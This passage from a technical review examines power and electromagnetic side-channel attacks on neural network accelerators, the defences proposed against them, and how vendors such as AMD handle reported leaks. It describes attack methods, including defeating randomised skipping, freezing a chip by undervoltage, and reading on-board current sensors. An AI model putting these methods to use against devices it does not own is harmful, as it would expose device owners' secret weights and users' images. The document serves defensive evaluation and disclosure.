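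The defence still passed a t-test with 5,000 timings per group. The test compared a fixed input with random inputs for one function at a time, so it could not show whether an observer could tell the functions apart. With the intended standard deviation of about 3.2 milliseconds, a comparison of ReLU and tanh would reach a t of 4.5 with roughly 1,600 timings of each function. *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* later reported a successful attack on a defence of this kind. Breier and colleagues estimate that the delays add 2.8% to 11% to the run time of a neuron with 4,096 inputs.

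MACPruning, a 2025 defence by Ding and colleagues, makes the timing vary with the secret. It randomly skips some first-layer multiplications, but only for pixels that matter little to the network's accuracy. The skipping misaligns the traces and changes which products are in each sum, which should make the number of traces an attacker needs grow exponentially.

In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) built their own version on an ARM Cortex-M4 because Ding and colleagues had not released theirs. The program produced different power patterns for important pixels, unimportant pixels it processed and unimportant pixels it skipped. An attacker who knew the program could label every multiplication, extract those for important pixels and join them into aligned traces. CPA on these traces recovered 96% of the important weights among the first eight weights of each first-layer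 neuron.

Casalino and colleagues also outline an attack on a version without branches. The program never skips important pixels, so they stand out statistically even if every pixel takes the same time to process. An attacker could realistically know the program, since a buyer may be able to study the product or its documentation.

### Noise and balanced logic

A designer can also add noise with circuits that draw random amounts of power. Noise ten times as strong makes a first-order attack take about 100 times as many traces, and noise helps even more if the circuit is masked.

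Mohammadi and colleagues describe a defence that uses ring oscillators to generate noise, and point out that noise increases energy consumption. Noise with a regular pattern is less useful because an attacker can filter it out. On a shared FPGA, a provider that bans ring oscillators because they can serve as sensors would also have to reject this defence.

Balanced logic is designed to draw the same power for every value. In one common design, two wires represent each bit, one carrying its value and the other the opposite. The circuit resets both wires to 0 before each new value, then raises exactly one of them. An eight-bit number therefore always causes eight rises, however many ones it contains.

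The two wires must also use the same energy. If one uses 2% more than the other, the energy difference between a 0 and a 1 is a fiftieth of what it would be for a single wire that rises only for a 1. With the same noise, an attacker would need 2,500 times as many traces, but the protection is still incomplete. For example, the balanced gates that MaskedNet used for its sign bit leaked.

Balancing the wires is difficult on an FPGA because software chooses their routes through the chip. Dubey and colleagues cite an attack that used a small antenna against a well-balanced circuit. The total power of a pair of wires may be constant, but an antenna close to one of them picks up that wire more strongly.

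### Two protected convolution layers

Reordering operations can also provide protection without random numbers. In *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization* (2025), Zhu, Lin and Zhou rearranged a convolutional layer so that it multiplies one input value by the weights of several output channels at once. Their original circuit computed the products within each filter in parallel.

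The experiments used the first layers of LeNet-5, VGG-16 and MobileNet, implemented on a PYNQ-Z2 board in a setup that imitated a shared FPGA. Attacks on the original circuits found the correct weight more than 96% of the time. The new arrangement reduced this to about 24% for LeNet-5 and less than 4.5% for the other two. The correct weight's average position in the attacker's list of 256 guesses was above 45 for LeNet-5 and between 100 and 130 for VGG-16 and MobileNet. Random guessing would give an average of about 128.

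This fits the earlier finding that parallel units sharing an input interfere with each other. The LeNet-5 circuit processed six channels at once, while the others processed at least eight, about the number at which CPA failed on the Artix-7. An attacker cannot isolate a weight by setting all the other inputs to zero, because the remaining input is still multiplied by one weight in every channel.

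Zhu and colleagues do not state the number of traces or test an attack designed for the new arrangement. In such an attack, the attacker might use a local antenna, or subtract the power of channels whose weights they have already found. The low success rates show that one attack stopped working, but the arrangement may be less secure against others.

In *Information Leakage Mitigation to Protect the Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rajabzadeh and Jahanian (2026) report protecting a LeNet layer on a Zynq-7020 with about 6% more area. Their design belongs with masking, although its overhead is closer to that of hiding. In their tests, they used an on-chip sensor and set every input except one to zero. CPA recovered a 16-bit weight from 20,000 traces of the original circuit but failed with 160,000 traces of each of three protected versions.

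The version with the lowest overhead, 5%, XORs both factors with a random number, multiplies them and corrects the result with a second number. This correction depends on the secret weight. With a random number of 1, the factors 5 and 3 become 4 and 2, so the circuit has to XOR their product, 8, with 7 to get 15. For the factors 5 and 2, it has to XOR with 6. Computing the correction can therefore leak the weight, and the output is the ordinary, unmasked product.

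The other two versions use masked gates in the adder or multiplier. Rajabzadeh and Jahanian also used the correlations they measured to calculate how many traces an attack might need. The minimums ranged from 19,152 to 65,506 across the three versions. They left leakage tests and second-order attacks to future work. The failed attacks are useful evidence, but they do not establish that a network can have first-order security for 6% more area.

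### Training a network to leak less

A network's weights also affect how much its power consumption reveals about an image. Meyers describes a way to choose weights that leak less without changing the accelerator. He and his colleagues recorded power traces from a ZCU104 board for many combinations of images and weights, then used them to train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the trace for any combination.

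Training requires calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the leakage, which is possible with the surrogate but not with the chip. The researchers trained the digit classifier both to recognise the digits and to make the predicted trace the same for every image. They then repeated the Power2Picture attack, which reconstructs images from traces, and counted how many reconstructions the classifier recognised.

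| Accelerator | Reconstructed digits recognised | Structural similarity to the originals |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fixed in the circuit | 65.75% | 0.56 |
| Weights streamed from memory | 38.70% | 0.34 |
| Weights streamed, with the new training | 22.07% | 0.25 |

Guessing would give 10%, so some information still leaked. Much of the improvement came from streaming the weights, which was needed to change them without rebuilding the circuit. The training reduced the remaining recognition rate by about 43% and lowered classification accuracy by less than one percentage point. It added no hardware or run time.

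The method reduces only the leakage that the surrogate can predict. A different sensor or attack might pick up patterns that the surrogate does not predict, and a new circuit layout might need a new surrogate. The method protects the user's images, but it was not tested against an attacker trying to recover the weights. Meyers recommends using it in addition to other defences.

### Replacing pixel values

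*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* tests a defence against an attacker who classifies photographs from the Hamming weights of their pixels. Before inference, the circuit replaces each pixel's value with another from a fixed table. The new value may differ from the original by at most a set budget of 30, 60 or 90 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

The defence looked promising on real sensor data. Without it, at least one of the attacker's classifiers recognised each of six high-contrast photographs. With a budget of 30, they recognised only three. But when Etim and colleagues then used software to test the defence on 50,000 photographs, it reduced the victim's accuracy far more than the attacker's.

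They also retrained the attacker's classifiers on altered photographs. The table shows accuracies for three types of network, each used as both a victim and an attacker.

| Network | Budget | Victim, before | Victim, after | Attacker, not retrained | Attacker, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 30 | 72.4% | 28.5% | 60.6% | 57.4% |
| VGG-19 | 90 | 72.4% | 2.4% | 52.9% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | 30 | 79.7% | 67.6% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
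| ViT-L/16 | 90 | 79.7% | 23.5% | 45.5% | 56.5% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 30 | 84.1% | 73.2% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| ConvNeXt Large | 90 | 84.1% | 49.8% | 66.6% | 71.5% |

The VGG-19 attacker's accuracy was 63.6% without the defence, so a budget of 30 lowered it by three percentage points and lowered the victim's accuracy by almost 44. At a budget of 90, retraining helped all five types of attacker tested. At 30 and 60, the defence had barely affected the attackers, so they had little accuracy to regain, and two types did slightly worse after retraining.

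The victim lost more because the rule for choosing replacements selects the value with the largest change in brightness for each step in Hamming weight. In practice, every pixel's Hamming weight, which the attacker observes, changes by only one. The brightness that the victim's network receives changes by an average of 29 levels at a budget of 30.

Etim and colleagues suggest reversing the rule to get a large change in Hamming weight from a small change in brightness, for example by replacing 128 with 127. At a budget of 30, this would change the Hamming weight by 3.5 on average and the brightness by 15.6 levels. They have not tested this, nor did they retrain the victim's networks on altered photographs, though retraining might restore some of the networks' accuracy.

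A better table would still be the same for every image, so an attacker who knows it can apply it to any number of training photographs and learn what the altered versions look like. Cryptographers assume that attackers know everything about a system except its secret key, and a fixed public table has no key. Testing the defence against the attacker's old classifiers therefore measures only how well it works against someone who doesn't know about it.

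Etim and colleagues recommend drawing a new secret alteration for each inference. The attacker could then train on many random alterations but would not know which one the victim had used. This should work best when the accelerator processes each image only once. If a camera records a still scene, the attacker can average many traces of nearly the same image. An evaluator should therefore test the defence on repeated images, with an attacker trained on randomly altered images.

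## How vendors handle reported leaks

Vendors often learn from outside researchers that their products leak. In coordinated disclosure, the researchers first report the flaw to the vendor privately. The vendor confirms it, and the two sides agree to delay publication while the vendor prepares a remedy. This delay is called an embargo. The vendor then publishes an advisory with instructions for customers, and the researchers publish their paper.

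The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers the investigation and repair inside the company. Advisories also draw on two public catalogues. A CVE number identifies one vulnerability in particular products, and a CWE number identifies a type of weakness. CWE-1300, "Improper Protection of Physical Side Channels", covers leaks through power use and radiation, and CWE-208 covers run times that depend on secret data.

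According to AMD's *Security is a Priority*, the company's security team logs each report, passes it to the right engineers, checks the flaw and judges its severity. If the flaw needs a remedy, the team plans one with the product's developers, then notifies customers or publishes an advisory. AMD asks researchers to name the product and version, describe how they found the flaw and what harm it could do, include code that demonstrates the flaw, and say when they plan to publish.

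A 90-day embargo is common, but AMD says most cases need longer because other companies have to build the fix into their own products. For example, if AMD revised its neural network accelerator, the DPU, a camera manufacturer that used it would have to rebuild its FPGA design, test it and send an update to every camera.

Researchers sometimes allow less time. *Chypothermia* (2026), an attack that freezes an FPGA's clock, was reported to AMD and Microchip, another FPGA maker, on 15 June 2026, with a planned embargo of 45 days. AMD acknowledged the report three days later. Confirming a flaw can take longer. AMD took 40 days to confirm the attack in *Memory Scraping Attack on Xilinx FPGAs* (2024), which recovers private data that finished programs leave in memory.

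AMD publishes two kinds of advisory. A Security Bulletin gives guidance on a vulnerability with a new CVE number, while a Security Brief usually covers a report for which AMD has not issued a CVE number. AMD may publish a brief even if it does not consider its products affected. Many companies track vulnerabilities by CVE number, so they can easily overlook a brief.

### What an update can change

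An FPGA loads its configuration when it starts, so a manufacturer can replace the accelerator in a product that customers already own. A new configuration could, for example, stop skipping zeros or shuffle the order of operations. It has to fit on the chip, which may rule out masking if the accelerator already fills half of the FPGA. Manufacturers that use AMD's DPU depend on AMD for changes inside it, because AMD encrypts the design files.

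An update cannot change the voltage monitor and configuration port built into an AMD chip, or the current sensors and exposed memory bus on a board. A manufacturer can sometimes work around a hardware flaw in software or with an additional circuit in the programmable logic. However, AMD warns in its support policy that some security fixes may be available only in newer products.

### AMD's advisories on FPGAs

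AMD has published three recent advisories on physical attacks against FPGAs. They concern FPGAs in general and do not mention neural networks.

AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* (SB-8018, September 2025) describes a way to freeze a chip. Below a certain supply voltage, transistors can no longer switch, but registers and memory keep their contents. An attacker who lowers the voltage into this range fast enough stops the chip before it can react, then has unlimited time to read the stored values through a side channel. This defeats designs that protect a key by deleting it soon after use.

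The researchers demonstrated the attack on an Artix-7 FPGA, where the built-in voltage monitor responded too slowly. AMD believes that the Artix-7 and Kintex-7 families are affected. It listed 12 other products and product families as under investigation, and still did so in a December 2025 revision. These include the Zynq UltraScale+ chips and Kria modules on which several of the DPU experiments ran.

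AMD leaves it to customers to decide whether the attack matters for their product. It advises those who think it does to add a circuit that detects a stopped clock and a reset that works without a clock. This remedy worked in the researchers' tests, but AMD has not confirmed that it works. The detection circuit's design matters because an earlier circuit for detecting a stopped clock failed against the attack.

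A reset can clear flip-flops immediately, but block RAM normally keeps its contents until the circuit overwrites them, one address at a time. A designer who stores an accelerator's secret weights in block RAM would therefore have to check whether any survive the reset.

The other two advisories concern optical probing, in which an attacker shines light on the back of the bare chip and observes how the reflection changes. Manufacturers encrypt configuration files so that competitors cannot copy their designs, but the data have to cross parts of the chip unencrypted. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (SB-8022, February 2026) covers an attack on the connection the chip uses to check its configuration for errors. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (SB-8034, September 2026) covers an attack on the port through which a running design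 reconfigures part of the chip. The second attack threatens designs that decrypt their own configuration data in the programmable logic.

AMD placed both attacks outside the threat model of its 7-series FPGAs, so it never promised protection against them. In February it advised customers to keep systems closed except for maintenance by authorised staff. In September it also told them not to assume that the configuration stays secret from anyone who physically possesses the device. For products at higher risk, it suggested enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering, and coatings that make the back of the chip harder to reach.

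These attacks could matter to the owner of a neural network, although AMD does not discuss that case. If the weights are part of the configuration file, an attacker who recovers the unencrypted file also gets the weights, without correlating power traces. The file also describes the circuit, so someone who decodes it could work out the architecture of a dataflow accelerator.

### The comparison with server memory

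Researchers broke the confidentiality of encrypted data on AMD server processors by placing a device on the connection between the processor and its DDR5 memory. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (SB-3040, 2025) that it planned no mitigation, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP encrypts the memory of virtual machines so that cloud customers do not have to trust the operator.

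Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that secure enclaves are supposed to withstand attackers with physical access. A cloud operator can open the servers and controls the operating system's kernel, and the attack requires both.

AMD sometimes fixes flaws that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack on SEV-SNP that needs physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD released firmware updates against it in December 2025. AMD probably treated this attack differently because a firmware update can correct faulty firmware, while hiding the traffic on a memory bus would probably take new hardware or much slower memory access.

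### Findings about neural network accelerators

No advisory was found for any of the attacks on commercial accelerators in this comparison. AMD's list of advisories up to June 2026 has no entry for leakage from its neural network DPU or for AmpereBleed, the attack that uses a board's current sensors. AMD's disclosure policy covers "DPUs", but the abbreviation there probably stands for data processing units, which handle network traffic.

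Zhang and colleagues do not mention reporting AmpereBleed to AMD or receiving a reply. A search found no public record that Gongye and colleagues reported their DPU findings to AMD or that AMD answered. Either team may have contacted AMD privately, so the lack of advisories does not show that AMD ignored a report.

AmpereBleed closely resembles a problem that AMD fixed on its CPUs. In 2020, researchers from Graz University of Technology and the CISPA research centre carried out a power side-channel attack using the processor's energy readings, which Linux made available to ordinary programs. AMD listed the flaw under a CVE number and restricted the readings to privileged users. It issued CVE numbers for two more power side channels on CPUs in 2023, so it does not treat all power leakage as out of scope.

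Zhang and colleagues recommend the same restriction for FPGA boards. They found 14 to 22 of the sensors on each of the eight boards they listed. A general fix would need new drivers or kernels on every affected device, and older systems that no longer receive updates would stay exposed. Responsibility is also divided among Texas Instruments, which makes the sensors, AMD, which supplies the boards and a Linux image for them, and the other developers who maintain the Linux kernel. A company that builds its own Linux image for a product can restrict the readings itself without waiting for any of them.

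Google's involvement in TPUXtract, the attack that recovered network architectures from the Edge TPU, is better documented. Kurian and colleagues disclosed the vulnerability to Google, as NC State's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models* confirms. They also thank six Google employees for feedback and list Google's Research Scholar programme among their funders. No public reply, advisory or fix was found, and it is unclear from the acknowledgements whether Google considers the leak a vulnerability it should fix.

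Google cannot change the circuits of an Edge TPU after selling it, but software could make the attack harder. Kurian and colleagues suggest, but did not test, inserting dummy operations at random points, reordering layers where the network allows it, or running unrelated operations at the same time. Two members of the team, Dubey and Aysu, later tested a different method in *Stochastic Training for Side-Channel Resilient AI* (2025). They trained networks with interchangeable configurations and switched between them at random during inference. On the Edge TPU, this reduced the leakage and made the t-values grow more slowly over 20,000 traces. A network's owner could adopt such a method without waiting for Google, but the t-values still grew, so an attacker with more traces may still succeed.

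### The dispute over physical access

Vendors have good reasons to exclude some physical attacks. AMD points out that optical probing needs unrestricted access to the back of the chip and the kind of equipment used in failure-analysis laboratories. FPGAs are also general-purpose products, and many run in locked buildings. Protecting every chip would make all customers pay for something only some need, although the advisories do not discuss cost. Customers who expect a determined attacker can instead add protection to individual products.

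Researchers reply that this reasoning does not suit edge devices, which run neural networks in people's homes, cars and workplaces. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues argue that such hardware is far easier for attackers to reach than a server and often processes faces or medical images. They reconstructed input images from the radiation of an Edge TPU. Zhang and colleagues note that Subaru has sold over a million vehicles whose driver-assistance systems use chips that combine ARM processors with an FPGA.

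The disagreement depends largely on who owns the secret and who holds the device. A hospital that owns both the scans and the accelerator can follow AMD's advice and restrict physical access. But if a manufacturer sells cameras that contain its secret weights, the attacker may be the buyer, whose physical access the manufacturer cannot restrict. AMD's advice then amounts to a warning to protect the weights some other way.

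Attacks that require "physical access" vary widely in difficulty. Exposing the back of a chip and probing it optically is much harder than holding an antenna near a chip in a product on sale, and AmpereBleed needs no physical access. AMD's position is therefore strong for optical attacks on general-purpose FPGAs. It would be weaker for electromagnetic radiation from an accelerator that AMD sells for edge devices, and it would not justify letting every program read electrical current measurements.

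AMD's policy allows such distinctions, since its exclusion of attacks that need physical access applies only "in some situations". AMD told researchers in *Thank you for your Interest* (2024) that it welcomes reports on any product but pays rewards only for products on its list. Even if AMD decided not to fix a leak in the DPU, a published statement would help camera manufacturers, who would know before choosing the accelerator that they had to protect their weights themselves.

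### What a useful report and advisory contain

A side-channel leak is harder to describe than an ordinary software bug because its severity depends on the observer's equipment and patience. Researchers and vendors can each supply part of what customers need to know.

| Item | Researchers' report | Vendor's advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Affected versions | The chip, board, accelerator configuration and software they tested | All affected versions, and those still under investigation |
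| Observer | The access, equipment and prior knowledge the attack needs | Whether the product is meant to resist this observer |
| Traces | The number needed, the recording time and the success rate | The same figures with the mitigation in place |
| Test data | Traces, inputs and known weights, with code to repeat the analysis | A test that customers can run on their own designs |
| Interim measures | Changes they have tried, including those that failed | Steps customers can take now, and what they cost |
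| Residual risk | Attacks that still work | Leaks that remain, and devices that cannot receive the fix |

Each customer compiles an FPGA accelerator with their own settings, so a release number does not fully identify it. The researchers should therefore send the compiled configuration file if they can. They should also use a network and images that they are free to share, so that the vendor can repeat the experiment without receiving another company's weights or a patient's scan. Both sides can use the leakage-test protocol described earlier to compare the product before and after a change.

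Converting traces into time makes the risk easier to judge. If an attack on a camera needs 20,000 traces and the camera processes ten images a second, the attacker needs about 33 minutes of recording. If an update shuffles the operations and the best attack then needs 16 times as many traces, recording takes almost nine hours. That would stop someone with brief access to the camera, but not a buyer who can leave it running overnight, so the vendor's advisory should give the new recording time instead of describing the leak as fixed.
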